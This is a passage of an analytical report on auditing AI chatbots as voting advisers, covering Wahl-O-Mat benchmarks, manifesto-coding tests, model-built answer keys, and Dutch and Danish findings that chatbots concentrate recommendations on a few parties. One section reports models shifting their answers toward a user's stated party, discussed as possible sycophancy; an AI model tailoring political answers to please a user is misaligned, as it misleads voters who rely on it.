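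These rates describe errors about single positions, so they don't give the share of voters who would receive the wrong recommendation. As a rough calculation, at Wahl.Chat's rates a party would have about two reversed answers and seven that were one step off among the 38 statements. If every error moved the party's score in the same direction, the score would change by 2 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 11 points out of 76, without double weights. Usually some errors would raise the score and others lower it. They would cancel least for the party that fits the voter best, because errors on statements where the two agree can only lower its score. A five-point lead like the one in the agency's example could easily disappear, but a twenty-point lead would very probably survive.

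Dormuth and colleagues repeated some questions a few days later and could not reproduce all the results, particularly for Wahl.Chat, which its makers may have updated in the meantime. The 25 per cent figure therefore applies only to early February 2025.

### What models know about the parties

*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) uses more of Wahl-O-Mat's archive. It has 418 statements from ten state elections and one federal election between 2021 and 2023, with the answers and reasons of 67 parties. For example, the Greens and the SPD agreed with a statement from Berlin that the city should accept more asylum seekers, and the AfD disagreed.

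In January 2025 they tested six models, all now old: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Command and Command R+ from Cohere. The analysis covers the SPD, CDU/CSU, Greens, FDP, AfD and Die Linke.

To test knowledge, the researchers asked each model how a named party had responded to a statement, and counted only exact matches. GPT-4o was the most accurate and Command the least. The models did worst on the SPD and CDU/CSU, although both are large, widely covered parties near the centre. Perhaps their answers are harder to infer from a general idea of the party. A model can guess the AfD's answer on asylum just from the party being far right, but this works less well for a party that combines positions from both sides.

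The test was a little harder than it needed to be. The question, as Batzner and colleagues print it, does not specify the state or the year, and a party's answer to a similar statement may vary between elections. Because only exact matches counted, "neutral" instead of "agree" was treated as completely wrong, whereas Wahl-O-Mat would give the party one point out of two for the same mismatch.

### What models answer for themselves

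Both studies also had models give their own answers to the statements. Dormuth and colleagues put the 38 statements from 2025 to GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models, five times each, and sometimes had to tell a model to act as a human or a voter to get an answer. Averaged over the three models, agreement was 79 per cent with the Greens, 77 with the SPD, 76 with Die Linke, 63 with BSW, 47 with the CDU/CSU, 45 with the FDP and 28 with the AfD. They call this a significant bias, but it is in the models' own leanings, not their advice.

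On Wahl-O-Mat's scale, random answers score at least 50 per cent on average with any party, and so does answering "neutral" every time. A score of 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a model shares half of a party's views. The models' agreement with the CDU/CSU and FDP was close to what random answers would produce, and only their agreement with the AfD was clearly lower.

Batzner and colleagues show how much the half-credit for neutral answers matters by scoring the same responses twice, once by Wahl-O-Mat's method and once counting only identical answers. The table gives the percentage agreement for three of the models they tested.

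| Model | Greens, Wahl-O-Mat scoring | Greens, identical answers | AfD, Wahl-O-Mat scoring | AfD, identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 60.9 | 34.6 | 19.5 |
| Command R+ | 70.0 | 61.8 | 41.3 | 36.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 56.8 | 13.6 | 51.2 | 4.2 |

Judging by the figures for identical answers, Claude 2.1 seems to have mostly declined to take a side. It earned half-credit on roughly nine statements in ten and looks the most balanced of the three under Wahl-O-Mat's scoring. A model can score similarly with every party because it agrees with each about equally often or because it keeps answering "neutral".

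A model's leaning also doesn't predict where it will be inaccurate. Wahl.Chat deviated least often for the AfD, in 21 per cent of cases, and most often for the Greens, in 32 per cent. If it had inherited a leaning like GPT-4o's and this had distorted its account of the parties, one would expect more errors on the AfD than on the Greens. The deviations therefore need another explanation, although five parties are too few to rule out any influence from a leaning.

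### What changes when the user names a party

In a separate experiment, Batzner and colleagues told the models that the user was a leading member of parliament. The prompt gave the politician's name, party, gender, year of birth and education in the form "I am ...", and the model then responded to the statements as before. When the user was a CDU/CSU politician, agreement with the CDU/CSU rose by over 24 per cent for GPT-4o, over 12 per cent for Command R+ and little more than 2 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet. The Claude result is hard to interpret, because a model that keeps answering "neutral" will also appear unaffected by the user's identity.

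AI researchers often call this kind of shift sycophancy, meaning that a model adapts its answers to please the user. Batzner and colleagues doubt that the term fits here. When they changed "I am" to "You are", which asks the model to play the politician, the responses were almost the same. The models may have treated the politician's name as a cue to play a role in both cases.

The shift was also incomplete. In an earlier version of the paper, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) report that with the AfD's Alice Weidel as the user, GPT-3.5's agreement with the AfD rose from 43 to 55 per cent, but its agreement with the CDU/CSU and the FDP was higher, at 63 per cent each. This doesn't mean the model would advise an AfD supporter to vote for the CDU.

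Neither study tested recommendations, though Wahl-O-Mat would make this fairly easy. An auditor could enter a test profile of 38 answers into Wahl-O-Mat, give the same answers to a chatbot and ask it to recommend a party. The advice would count as wrong only if that party was more than a few points behind Wahl-O-Mat's top match. If the chatbot can search the web, the auditor should check whether it looks up the parties' published answers. Looking them up would be a good way to advise the voter, but a good result would then reveal little about how the chatbot handles questions that Wahl-O-Mat doesn't include.

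### Why parties might answer strategically

The parties' own answers provide an answer key with exact wording and current positions, and they cover small parties that Atkinson and Saproza's key left out. The written reasons help a critic see how each party understood the statement.

But parties know that their answers affect how often Wahl-O-Mat will rank them first. Suppose a party opposes a popular measure that 60 out of 100 users support, 30 oppose and 10 are neutral on. If it honestly answers "disagree", it earns 30 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 70 points from these users. If it claims to be neutral, it earns 60 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 30 × 1 = 110. Falsely answering "agree" would earn 130, but opponents could easily expose that lie, while a "neutral" answer can look open-minded. However, a party that answered "neutral" to everything would get only half the possible points from users with firm views, and would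 rarely be anyone's best match.

There is evidence that parties do this. *Read Between the Lines* (Dieing and Siefken, 2025) compared parties' neutral answers with their written explanations in 20 VAAs for German municipal elections in 2024. Parties often answered "neutral" when their explanation contained a position, and they did so more when a statement involved a trade-off between two goals. Linguistic cues such as the German subjunctive helped to identify these cases. The finding may not fully apply to federal elections, where parties have larger staffs and face more scrutiny. An explanation also can't prove a motive, since a party may choose "neutral" because it supports one half of a trade-off and rejects the other.

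Parties can also manipulate their answers without choosing "neutral". In Lithuania, a new party with no detailed programme seems to have told its candidates to answer a VAA by supporting both higher social spending and lower taxes, a combination that voters like but that is hard to pay for.

Wahl-O-Mat's political scientists check the parties' answers against documents before publication, and Marschall (2025), in *Der Wahl-O-Mat im Lichte der Bundestagswahl 2025*, confirms that a university research team helps with quality control. These checks should catch an answer that contradicts the manifesto. They are weaker when the manifesto is vague or doesn't cover the issue, which is also when parties are most tempted to answer "neutral" falsely. Parties also answer 80 to 100 statements before anyone knows which 38 will be shown to voters, which gives some further protection against false answers.

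Wagner and Ruusuvirta compared party positions from 13 VAAs in seven countries with expert surveys and manifestos. The sources agreed well on left–right and economic positions but less well on immigration and the environment. This suggests that strategic answers don't seriously distort parties' overall positions, but it is weak evidence about Wahl-O-Mat in particular, since VAAs obtain party positions in different ways. As a precaution, an auditor can read the parties' explanations, replace each doubtful "neutral" with the position the explanation implies, and check whether this changes the party given in the key.

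### Which statements, and promises or conduct

Even if every answer is honest, the choice of statements affects the result. The Wahl-O-Mat team prefers statements that divide the parties, which makes the parties easier to tell apart but also makes them look more different than they are. The number of statements on a subject also implicitly sets its weight in the score. In 2025, four of the 38 statements were about migration: turning asylum seekers away at the border, recruiting skilled workers abroad, work permits for asylum seekers and dual citizenship. Migration therefore made up about 11 per cent of the maximum score, or 19 per cent if a user doubled the weight of all four statements.

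Atkinson and Saproza's key has only three issues, so immigration gets a third of the weight for a voter who rates them all equally important. The same voter could get different parties from the two keys even if the experts and the parties agreed on every position. An auditor checking Gemini's AfD recommendations against Wahl-O-Mat would have to adjust the weights first, or the comparison would mostly reflect the difference in weights.

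Wahl-O-Mat also records what parties say they want, which may differ from what they do in parliament. Other German tools, such as Real-O-Mat and DeinWal, compare users' positions with parties' past votes instead. According to heise's *Bundestag election*, DeinWal lets users replay votes from the 2021–2025 parliament. Coalition agreements distort voting records, but a voter may still reasonably care more about a party's record than its promises. A chatbot that relies on the record would lose marks if it were graded against the promises. Auditors should therefore decide in advance whether they mean promises or voting records, and say so in the question they put to the chatbot.

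## Japan and South Korea: chatbots checked against coded manifestos

An answer key built from Wahl-O-Mat depends on an institution that collects the parties' answers before each election. An alternative is to use the Manifesto Project's coded manifestos, which cover 67 countries. Attia and Chudziak used them to test what chatbots know about parties in Japan and South Korea. Unlike the tests of voting advice around Japan's 2026 election, their benchmark includes no voters, so it can only show whether a model has the knowledge needed for good advice.

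### Order and level

The project's coders sort a programme's statements into categories, which gives the share of the text on each subject. Attia and Chudziak used ten categories and eight parties. The Japanese programmes are the 2021 ones of the Liberal Democrats, the Constitutional Democrats, Komeito and the Communists. The South Korean programmes are the 2020 ones of the Democratic Party, the United Future Party, the Justice Party and the People Party. A category with less than 1 per cent of a programme counted as "not a stated priority", 1 to 5 per cent as minor emphasis, 5 to 10 per cent as moderate and more than 10 per cent as major.

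Seven models answered questions in English without seeing the programmes or searching the web. They were Command A, Mistral Large, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Some questions named one party and asked how much it emphasised an issue. Others named all four parties in a country and asked which emphasised the issue most and which least. The results below, in per cent, leave out the category "Economic Goals" because its name is misleading.

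| Task | Models correct | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1 | 22.2 |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3 | 27.8 |
| Place one party at the right level | 22.4 | 37.9 |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8 | 80.7 |

Each task needs its own baseline because a constant answer does much better on some tasks than on others. The models scored about 58 per cent both at naming the top party and at placing a party within one level, but only the first is a good result. About 38 per cent of the correct levels were "not a stated priority", 28 per cent were minor, 14 per cent moderate and 19 per cent major. Always answering "minor" requires no knowledge of either country, but it would be within one level in every case except the major ones, or about 80 per cent of the time, which is 22 points better than the models.

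The baseline for naming the top party is too easy to beat because it names the same party every time, even in questions about the other country, where that party isn't an option. A fairer baseline would name one fixed party for each country. When four parties compete on nine issues, one of them must come first on at least three, so this baseline would be right at least a third of the time. It would probably reach about 40 per cent, since the original baseline of 22.2 per cent implies that one party came first on four issues. The models still do better than that, but by less than the factor of 2.6 that Attia and Chudziak report.

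The models were best at ordering parties that clearly differed. On the six issues where the parties did, the models identified the top party 69.6 per cent of the time but the bottom party only 38.5 per cent of the time. Chance would give 25 per cent for each. On the three issues where all the parties were at much the same level, the models' choice of top party was indistinguishable from chance.

Most of the wrong levels were too high. The models called an issue a moderate or major priority 72.2 per cent of the time, but the programmes supported this in only 33.7 per cent of cases. If a model rates one party's minor emphasis as moderate and another's moderate emphasis as major, both levels are wrong but the parties are still in the right order. Attia and Chudziak checked this by ranking the parties by the levels each model gave them. The ranking had the correct party first or last in 52.8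 per cent of the 36 usable cases, although only 24.3 per cent of the underlying levels were correct.

When the prompt also stated the coded levels of all four parties, correct placements rose to 95.6 per cent. The models then only had to find the right entry and repeat it. This shows that they could use the scale and the scoring worked, but not why they failed without the levels. They may not have known the levels, as Attia and Chudziak suspect, or they may have understood the labels differently. The Manifesto Project has 56 main categories, so the average category gets less than 2 per cent of a programme. A party that devotes 4 per cent to the environment gives it more than twice the average, which could sensibly be called "moderate", but counts as "minor" in the answer key. Giving the models the percentage limits, but not the parties' levels, would help to test which explanation is right.

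The scoring counted "don't know" answers as misses, which particularly affected Claude Sonnet because it gave that answer in 39 of 72 cases. Of the 33 levels it gave, 15 were correct and only two were more than one level off. Those may have been the easier cases, but a voter is better off with a model that answers "don't know" than with one that gives a made-up level.

The way researchers extract an answer from a model's prose can also distort the result. When each reply had to end with a labelled verdict, the models' choice of top party agreed with their own placements 86.2 per cent of the time. When a program searched the prose for the party name nearest to a phrase such as "the most", measured agreement was only 58.0 per cent. In about a quarter of replies, the program picked the same party as both most and least committed to the issue. An auditor who extracts recommended parties from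 free text this way could mistake the program's errors for inconsistent advice from the model.

### A key that records emphasis

This answer key measures how much attention each party gives an issue, so it is not enough to determine which party a voter agrees with. Suppose a voter wants coal power to end by 2030. Party A devotes 12 per cent of its programme to the environment and would end coal power in 2040, while Party B devotes 3 per cent and would end it in 2030. The key ranks A first on the environment, even though the voter agrees with B.

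The space a manifesto gives an issue is also an unreliable guide to the party's position on it. Corti and Siraj used language models to score 41 European manifestos and found a rank correlation of 0.45 between support for environmental protection and the space given to it. The correlation was only 0.11 for climate change, because some parties write a lot about climate policy in order to oppose it.

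How much a party seems to emphasize an issue also depends on the source. *Measuring party positions and issue salience with mass media and manifesto data* (Gessler and Hutter, 2026) compared manifestos with newspaper coverage of 111 election campaigns in 15 European countries. The two sources largely agreed on parties' positions but differed significantly on salience, especially for niche parties and non-economic issues. A chatbot that has learned about parties mainly from the news could therefore describe a party's campaign accurately and still score lower when checked against the manifesto, because the manifesto devotes different shares of its text to each issue.

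The category names can also mislead. Attia and Chudziak list one category as "Military", but the Manifesto Project counts only favourable mentions of the military in it and has a separate category for hostile ones. A pacifist party with a long chapter on closing bases would therefore score close to zero on "Military". If a model said that this party emphasised the military heavily, its answer would be reasonable but counted as wrong.

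"Economic Goals" caused more trouble because its name is misleading. It sounds like a measure of how much a party cares about the economy, but coders use it only for general economic statements that fit no other category. The models confidently called it a core priority for parties with detailed economic programmes. Yet a party that made 300 specific proposals on taxes, trade and technology would score zero, because coders would put them all in other categories, while a party that wrote 50 sentences about building a strong economy would score higher. Attia and Chudziak noticed the problem and reported the category separately. An auditor who chose categories by their names alone would have counted these answers as evidence that the models lacked knowledge of the parties.

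The programmes were also five and six years old when the study appeared in November 2026. The models had probably learned from much later text, so some of their apparent errors may reflect what the parties emphasised later. The results also don't show how well the models describe smaller parties, which Attia and Chudziak left out because a pilot had shown that the models knew little about them. A voter choosing from the full ballot would therefore be relying on models that know little about some of the parties on it.

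### When the order of the parties is enough

Suppose a chatbot has the correct order of three parties on immigration, with P the least strict, Q in the middle and R the strictest, but not the distances between them. The order is enough to advise a voter who wants the strictest or loosest rules on offer. It is also enough under the directional rule if immigration is the only issue, because that rule picks the party furthest out on the voter's side. Under a proximity rule, advising a voter in between may require the distances. In the table, P is at 2 and Q is at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and R has two possible positions.

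| Voter's position | Closest party if R is at 10 | Closest party if R is at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P |
| 7 | Q | R |
| 10 | R | R |

The parties are in the same order in both columns, but the voter at 7 should get different advice for each column. A voter who is stricter than Q and milder than R can still rule out P, whatever the distances. Q and R are then both defensible recommendations until someone measures how far apart they are.

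With two issues, the order of the parties is enough to match a voter at the end of both scales only if one party comes first on both issues. Otherwise, the match also depends on the distances. Suppose party Q is at 5 on immigration and 9 on lower taxes, and party R is at 10 on immigration and 3 on lower taxes. A voter at 10 on both is 5 + 1 = 6 away from Q and 0 + 7 = 7 away from R, so Q is the better match. If R is really at 5 on taxes, its distance drops to 5 and R is the better match, although the order of the parties on each issue is unchanged.

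The weights raise the same problem. Benoit and Laver, in *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, point out that adding an issue leaves the importance ranking of the others intact but changes their weights if all weights must add up to 1, because the new issue takes a share from the others. A proximity rule multiplies distances by weights, so it needs their numerical values, which depend on which issues the auditor includes.

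Most voters have views on several issues, so a chatbot that has only the order of the parties can narrow the choice but often can't pick a single party. To do that, it would need to look up the parties' positions, and the 95.6 per cent figure suggests that models can at least repeat those accurately once they have them.

### Language models as instruments

Some political scientists now use language models to measure party positions. An auditor in a country with no recent expert survey might be tempted to use one to build the answer key.

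The simplest method is to ask a model about parties without giving it any documents to read. In *Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a left–right scale by asking GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of European parties, given only their names and countries. For 2009, the scores correlated at 0.78 with the CHES experts' placements. They matched voters' placements less well and coded manifestos least well. Di Leo and colleagues conclude that the model captures a party's reputation more than its policies. The scores were also no better than existing measures at detecting changes in a party's position over time.

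Results are better when a model reads the manifesto. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, had three models summarise what 235 manifestos said about each of six issues, then score the summaries from 1 to 7. On most issues, the average scores correlated with experts' placements at between 0.87 and 0.92. This is about as high as such a figure can go, because when the researchers split the experts at random into two panels, the panels' placements correlated at only about 0.90.

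Decentralisation was the main exception. The models' scores correlated highly with one another but less well with the experts'. Hardly any manifesto opposes giving power to the regions, but experts believe that many parties oppose it. The disagreement doesn't show whether the models or the experts are right.

Coding a manifesto sentence by sentence seems to be harder. In *Using Generative AI to Calculate Party Positions*, Caliskan, Huang and colleagues (2024) had five models, all now old, apply the Manifesto Project's categories to 84 programmes from Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The left–right scores from the best model, ChatGPT 3.5, correlated with the human coders' at 0.86, but all five models placed parties closer to the centre than the human coders did.

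Caliskan and colleagues report that the models made parties look 73.64 per cent less extreme than they were, and the abstract of the journal version, Caliskan, Huang and colleagues (2025), repeats the figure. It is misleading. It comes from regressions that predict the human score from the model's, with slopes averaging about 1.74. A party that a model scores at 10 would therefore tend to get about 17 from the human coders, which makes the model's score about 42 per cent lower. That is still a large error for any rule that uses distances.

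Newer models still make many coding errors. Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, tested eight models on statements from 48 countries. The four stronger ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the same category as the human coder for 31 to 48 per cent of statements. They chose the right broad area, such as the economy or welfare, for 53 to 65 per cent. Rare categories made up more of the sample than of a typical manifesto, so these figures don't give the error rate for a whole manifesto.

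Some of these errors matter much more than others. Models most often label support for an anti-growth economy as environmental protection, which doesn't affect the project's left–right score because neither category counts towards it. They also often label incentives for businesses, a right-wing category, as market regulation, a left-wing one, and each such error moves the party's score to the left. The "Economic Goals" category causes difficulty here too. Models in Li and Fang's test often chose it for statements about economic growth, and one model in Caliskan and colleagues' study chose it for a German sentence about fighting unemployment, which the human coder had put under support for labour groups.

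Models are weaker at measuring salience than position. Benoit and Laver had Gemini 2.5 Pro read 246 whole manifestos and score the importance of six issues, with the scores adding up to a fixed total. Its scores correlated with experts' ratings at 0.48 on average. The correlation rose to 0.63 when the researchers converted the experts' ratings to the same kind of scale, which was possible for only 72 manifestos. Gemini's correlation with manifesto coding was 0.56. Gemini gave economic and social policy more weight than the experts did, much as the human coding does, perhaps because manifestos discuss these subjects at length whatever a party's priorities are. An auditor could therefore rely on models more for parties' positions than for their priorities.

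### Grading one model by another

An answer key built by one model is a doubtful standard for another model's advice, because both may have learned the same mistakes. Suppose a party has moved from 8 to 5 on an immigration scale without attracting much attention, and a rival is at 7. A voter at 8 should now be matched with the rival, but a chatbot that relies on old news stories still places the first party at 8 and recommends it. If the auditor builds the key with a second model that learned from the same stories, this chatbot would get full marks and one that used the new manifesto would lose them, because the audit would be measuring how alike the two models are.

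Errors that the two models don't share can make sound advice look biased. Suppose a radical party is really at 9 and a moderate one at 6, and the model that builds the key pulls every party halfway towards 5. The key then has them at 7 and 5.5. A voter at 7 is really closer to the moderate party, but the radical one is closer in the key. Across many voters, a chatbot with accurate positions would seem biased against the radical party.

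Averaging models from different companies removes some errors but not those they have in common. Corti and Siraj used three models from three companies, and all three placed parties greener than the experts did. Disagreement among the models was also only a rough sign of error. Its rank correlation with their distance from the experts was 0.36 for environmental protection and 0.43 for climate change. An auditor who sent a human only the cases on which the models disagreed would miss many errors.

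Di Leo and colleagues warn that scores produced by models could become training material for later models, which would then seem to confirm them. They searched ten years of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use for training, and found the expert, manifesto and voter data either missing or in a form that models can't read. This makes it less likely that GPT-3.5 was simply repeating the benchmark scores, but later models could still repeat scores published since.

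The first safeguard is to make the model work from a document. Benoit and Laver advise against asking a model for a party's priorities from memory because the answers, though often plausible, can't be traced to evidence. With a manifesto in the prompt, the auditor can ask for the sentence behind each score and have someone who knows the language check it. Removing party names tests whether the model is relying on reputation. When Benoit and colleagues removed the names from their summaries, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99, so reputation seems to have had little influence on the scoring. It could still have affected the summaries, which the models wrote from the original manifestos.

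Human coders should also code a random sample of statements without seeing the model's answers. A sample of 200 would estimate the model's error rate to within about 7 percentage points. It would be sensible to add extra statements from parties that are close competitors in the key, since errors there are most likely to change a recommendation. One coder is not enough, because in Li and Fang's recalculation of an older experiment, trained coders matched the official coding for only 47 per cent of the statements in a British text and 60 per cent in a New Zealand one. Two people should therefore code each statement independently and settle their differences before anyone compares the result with the model's.

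Checking the coding can't correct for unpopular policies that a party leaves out of its manifesto, so the auditor needs a second answer key from an expert survey or a voting advice application, even if it covers only some of the parties and issues. If a chatbot favours the same party under both keys, the finding no longer depends on another model's judgement. If the bias appears only under the model-built key, the two models disagree and the auditor can't yet tell which is wrong.

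## The Netherlands, 2025, and Denmark, 2026: advice concentrated on a few parties

Auditors in the Netherlands and Denmark gave chatbots sets of questionnaire answers that fitted a particular party or came from its candidates, presented them as a voter's views, and checked which party the chatbots recommended. In both countries, the chatbots recommended a few parties far more often than the rest.

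### The Dutch test

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its test on 21 October 2025, eight days before a parliamentary election. It gave 1,500 fictional voter profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat and asked for the three parties that best matched each profile, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025).

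Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes how the authority built the profiles. It took statements from two voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, and made sets of answers that fitted the various parties. It then checked whether the chatbots recommended the party behind each profile. If a profile fitted the Christian democratic CDA, for example, the correct recommendation was the CDA.

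Fifteen parties held seats in parliament at the time (Reuters, *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, 2025), so an even division would give each party 100 profiles. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports 200 per party, which would make 3,000. Both figures could be right if the authority made 1,500 profiles from each VAA. Either way, the profiles seem to have been spread evenly over the parties in parliament. The other 12 of the 27 parties on the ballot had none.

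Over 56 per cent of the chatbots' first recommendations went to either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot the figure was over 80 per cent, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the PVV received about 30 per cent and GroenLinks-PvdA about 25. The liberal parties D66 and VVD, the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals came first much less often. The CDA, the farmers' party BBB, the orthodox Protestant SGP and DENK almost never did, even when a profile matched one of them exactly.

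Chatbots assigned most left-wing progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing conservative ones to the PVV, and rarely recommended parties in the centre. The authority calls this a vacuum cleaner effect (*stofzuigereffect*).

The name describes a pattern without explaining its cause. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model may pick a party that fits the voter's side of politics and seems a safe choice, and that it may fail to tell similar parties apart. Prominence probably explains part of the pattern, since polls projected that the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA would win the most seats. But the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, even though it is a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage.

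Neutral answers might also contribute. Utrecht University tells voters that a VAA counts "neutral" as an opinion but leaves skipped statements out of the calculation. Suppose a centre party is neutral on 10 of 30 statements, and a larger party is never neutral but agrees with it on 18 of the other 20. For a voter with exactly the centre party's views, StemWijzer's method gives the centre party 30 matches and the larger party 18. If a chatbot treats "neutral" as having no opinion, the lead shrinks from 12 matches to 2, and a small error about either party could reverse it. An auditor could test this by replacing "neutral" with a sentence saying that the voter sees equally good arguments on both sides.

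### How many first places two parties should get

Advice can be concentrated on a few parties and still be correct. Whether 56 per cent is too much depends on how many of the profiles really belonged to the two parties.

The profiles were spread evenly over 15 parties, so two parties should get 2/15 of the first places, or about 13 per cent. They got 56 per cent. Even if the chatbots identified every profile of those two parties correctly, the other 43 per cent of first recommendations went to profiles of other parties and were therefore wrong. By the same calculation, the chatbot that named the two parties in over 80 per cent of cases was wrong at least 67 per cent of the time.

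These are minimum figures, because a chatbot can also confuse the other 13 parties with one another. The same subtraction works for any group of parties that gets more recommendations than it has in the answer key, but the result changes with the mix of profiles.

| Mix of profiles | Share the two parties should get | Minimum error if they get 56% | Minimum error if they get 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
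| Spread evenly over 15 parties | 13% | 43% | 67% |
| In proportion to the opinion polls | about 35% | 21% | 45% |
| Over half fit the two parties best | 56% | 0% | 24% |

The middle row uses polls that gave the two parties just over a third of the vote, according to Torre News' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning* (2025). Voting intentions are used here as a measure of which party fits each voter, but they are only a rough one. The people who ask chatbots for advice also differ from the electorate. In survey figures from the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2 per cent of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9 per cent of those aged 55 and older.

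The Dutch test therefore doesn't measure the share of real users who would get the wrong party. An even spread of profiles gives the small SGP as much weight as the PVV, and the chatbots did worst on some of the smaller parties. In the best case compatible with the 56 per cent figure, the chatbots are right about every PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA profile and 51 per cent of the others, which makes 57 per cent overall. If 35 per cent of users belonged with those two large parties, the same chatbots would be right for 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.51, or 68 per cent of all users.

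Auditors who use survey respondents or randomly invented voters can't assume that each party should get an equal share of recommendations, because some parties have more competitors nearby. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 10, with parties at 2, 6, 6.5, 7 and 9. The party at 2 is closest for the 40 per cent of voters below 4, while the party at 6.5 is closest for only the 5 per cent between 6.25 and 6.75. A perfect adviser would therefore recommend the party at 2 eight times as often as the party at 6.5. In the German test of Gemini, too, the key assigned only 5 per cent of voters to Die Linke, although an equal share among seven parties would have been 14 per cent.

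The best evidence against the Dutch chatbots is that they almost never put parties such as the CDA first, even for profiles that matched those parties exactly. This evidence doesn't depend on how many profiles each party had.

Before the Dutch municipal elections of 2026, the authority tested five chatbots, this time including Claude, and fewer than 1 per cent of their recommendations named a specific local party, according to Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*. Local parties often win a large share of the vote in these elections, so almost any realistic mix of voters should produce a higher percentage. Better estimates of the national parties' positions wouldn't help, because the chatbot first needs information about which parties are standing in the user's municipality.

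### Danish candidates as test voters

The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* describes how Stephanie Brandl and colleagues at Denmark's National Centre for AI in Society turned real candidates' answers to a candidate test into fictitious voters and asked chatbots to recommend a party for each. A candidate test is a VAA that matches voters with individual candidates, who answer the statements themselves. The team collected data in February and March 2026, around the time of the Danish general election, and tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models.

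The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and the free-market Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never put the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. All three are on the right or centre-right.

The University of Copenhagen stresses that the recommendations were far from evenly distributed, but an even distribution would be the wrong standard if some parties had more candidates among the profiles than others. Its announcement also gives no percentages, so it is unclear how much any party was over-recommended. The absence of some parties from the recommendations is stronger evidence of a problem. If Venstre's candidates were among the profiles, a model that never put Venstre first got every one of them wrong, however few there were.

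Obscurity is unlikely to explain the result for Venstre, one of the country's oldest and best-known parties. Newness can't be the whole explanation for the Denmark Democrats' result either, because the Moderates also fought their first general election in 2022 and got too many recommendations. Party names may have played a role. "Moderates" and "Liberal Alliance" both sound like descriptions of a voter's views, while Venstre is a centre-right party whose name means "left". This is speculation, but an auditor could easily test it by replacing the names with letters and supplying the parties' positions.

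The Danish pattern only partly resembles the Dutch one. Liberal Alliance may have taken voters from its neighbours on the right, much as the PVV did, but in Denmark a centre party also gained. This makes it harder to argue that chatbots generally push people towards the edges of a party system.

Brandl and colleagues separately tested the models' own leanings by asking them to respond to the statements and placing their answers on economic left–right and libertarian–authoritarian dimensions. All the models were in the centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

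Neither of those parties is among the three that the University of Copenhagen says were recommended too often. One of the three, Liberal Alliance, is well to the right of the models on economics. If the models had simply steered voters towards parties that shared their views, the Social Democrats and The Alternative should have gained most. A political leaning could still affect the advice less directly, for instance by making the models overlook parties on the right.

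### When candidates don't fit their own party

Candidates make good test voters in two respects: each one's answers are a combination of views that a real person holds, which may not be true of invented voters, and each party's candidates supply a range of opinions instead of a single official line. But candidates follow politics closely and probably have more consistent views than most voters, so their answers may be easier for a chatbot to match to a party than an ordinary user's.

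The main difficulty is deciding which party is correct. A candidate may have joined a party because of family, local politics or one issue that mattered more than the others, and may agree more with a similar party across the whole questionnaire. Scoring the advice against the candidate's own party would then count good advice as wrong.

This can happen often when parties are close together. Suppose two parties' average positions are half a point apart on a single scale, and each party's candidates are spread around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then 40 per cent of candidates are more than a quarter of a point from their own party's average in the other party's direction, which puts them closer to the other party. An adviser that applied a proximity rule perfectly would be marked right for only 60 per cent of candidates if the answer key listed each candidate's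 own party.

Asking more questions would reduce the share of candidates who are closer to the other party. With 16 unrelated issues, the same gap and spread on each, and straight-line distance, that share would be only 16 per cent. The actual improvement would be smaller because issues are related. For example, someone who wants lower taxes often wants less regulation too.

Alternatively, the auditor can expect the AI to recommend the party whose candidates' average answers are closest to the person's. The auditor should leave the candidate in question out of that average. Otherwise, in a party with five candidates, each candidate's answers make up a fifth of the average and pull it towards their own position. The average can also mislead when a party is divided, because it may describe a position that none of its candidates hold.

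It would be sensible to report results under both keys and, separately, for candidates who are clearly closest to their own party. But the choice of key can't easily explain why a party never comes first. Even if 40 per cent of Venstre's candidates were closer to another party, the other 60 per cent should still have produced recommendations for Venstre.

### First place, top three and distance lost

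The more parties there are, the more easily a small error changes which one ranks first. Three parties spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 10 are 5 points apart, while 15 parties are only 0.7 apart. If a voter stands exactly where one of the 15 does and the chatbot misplaces that party by one point, a neighbour becomes the closest match, whereas the same error with three parties wouldn't change the result. Parties have more room to differ when there are several issues, but most voters don't agree with any party on everything, so their best and second-best matches are often close.

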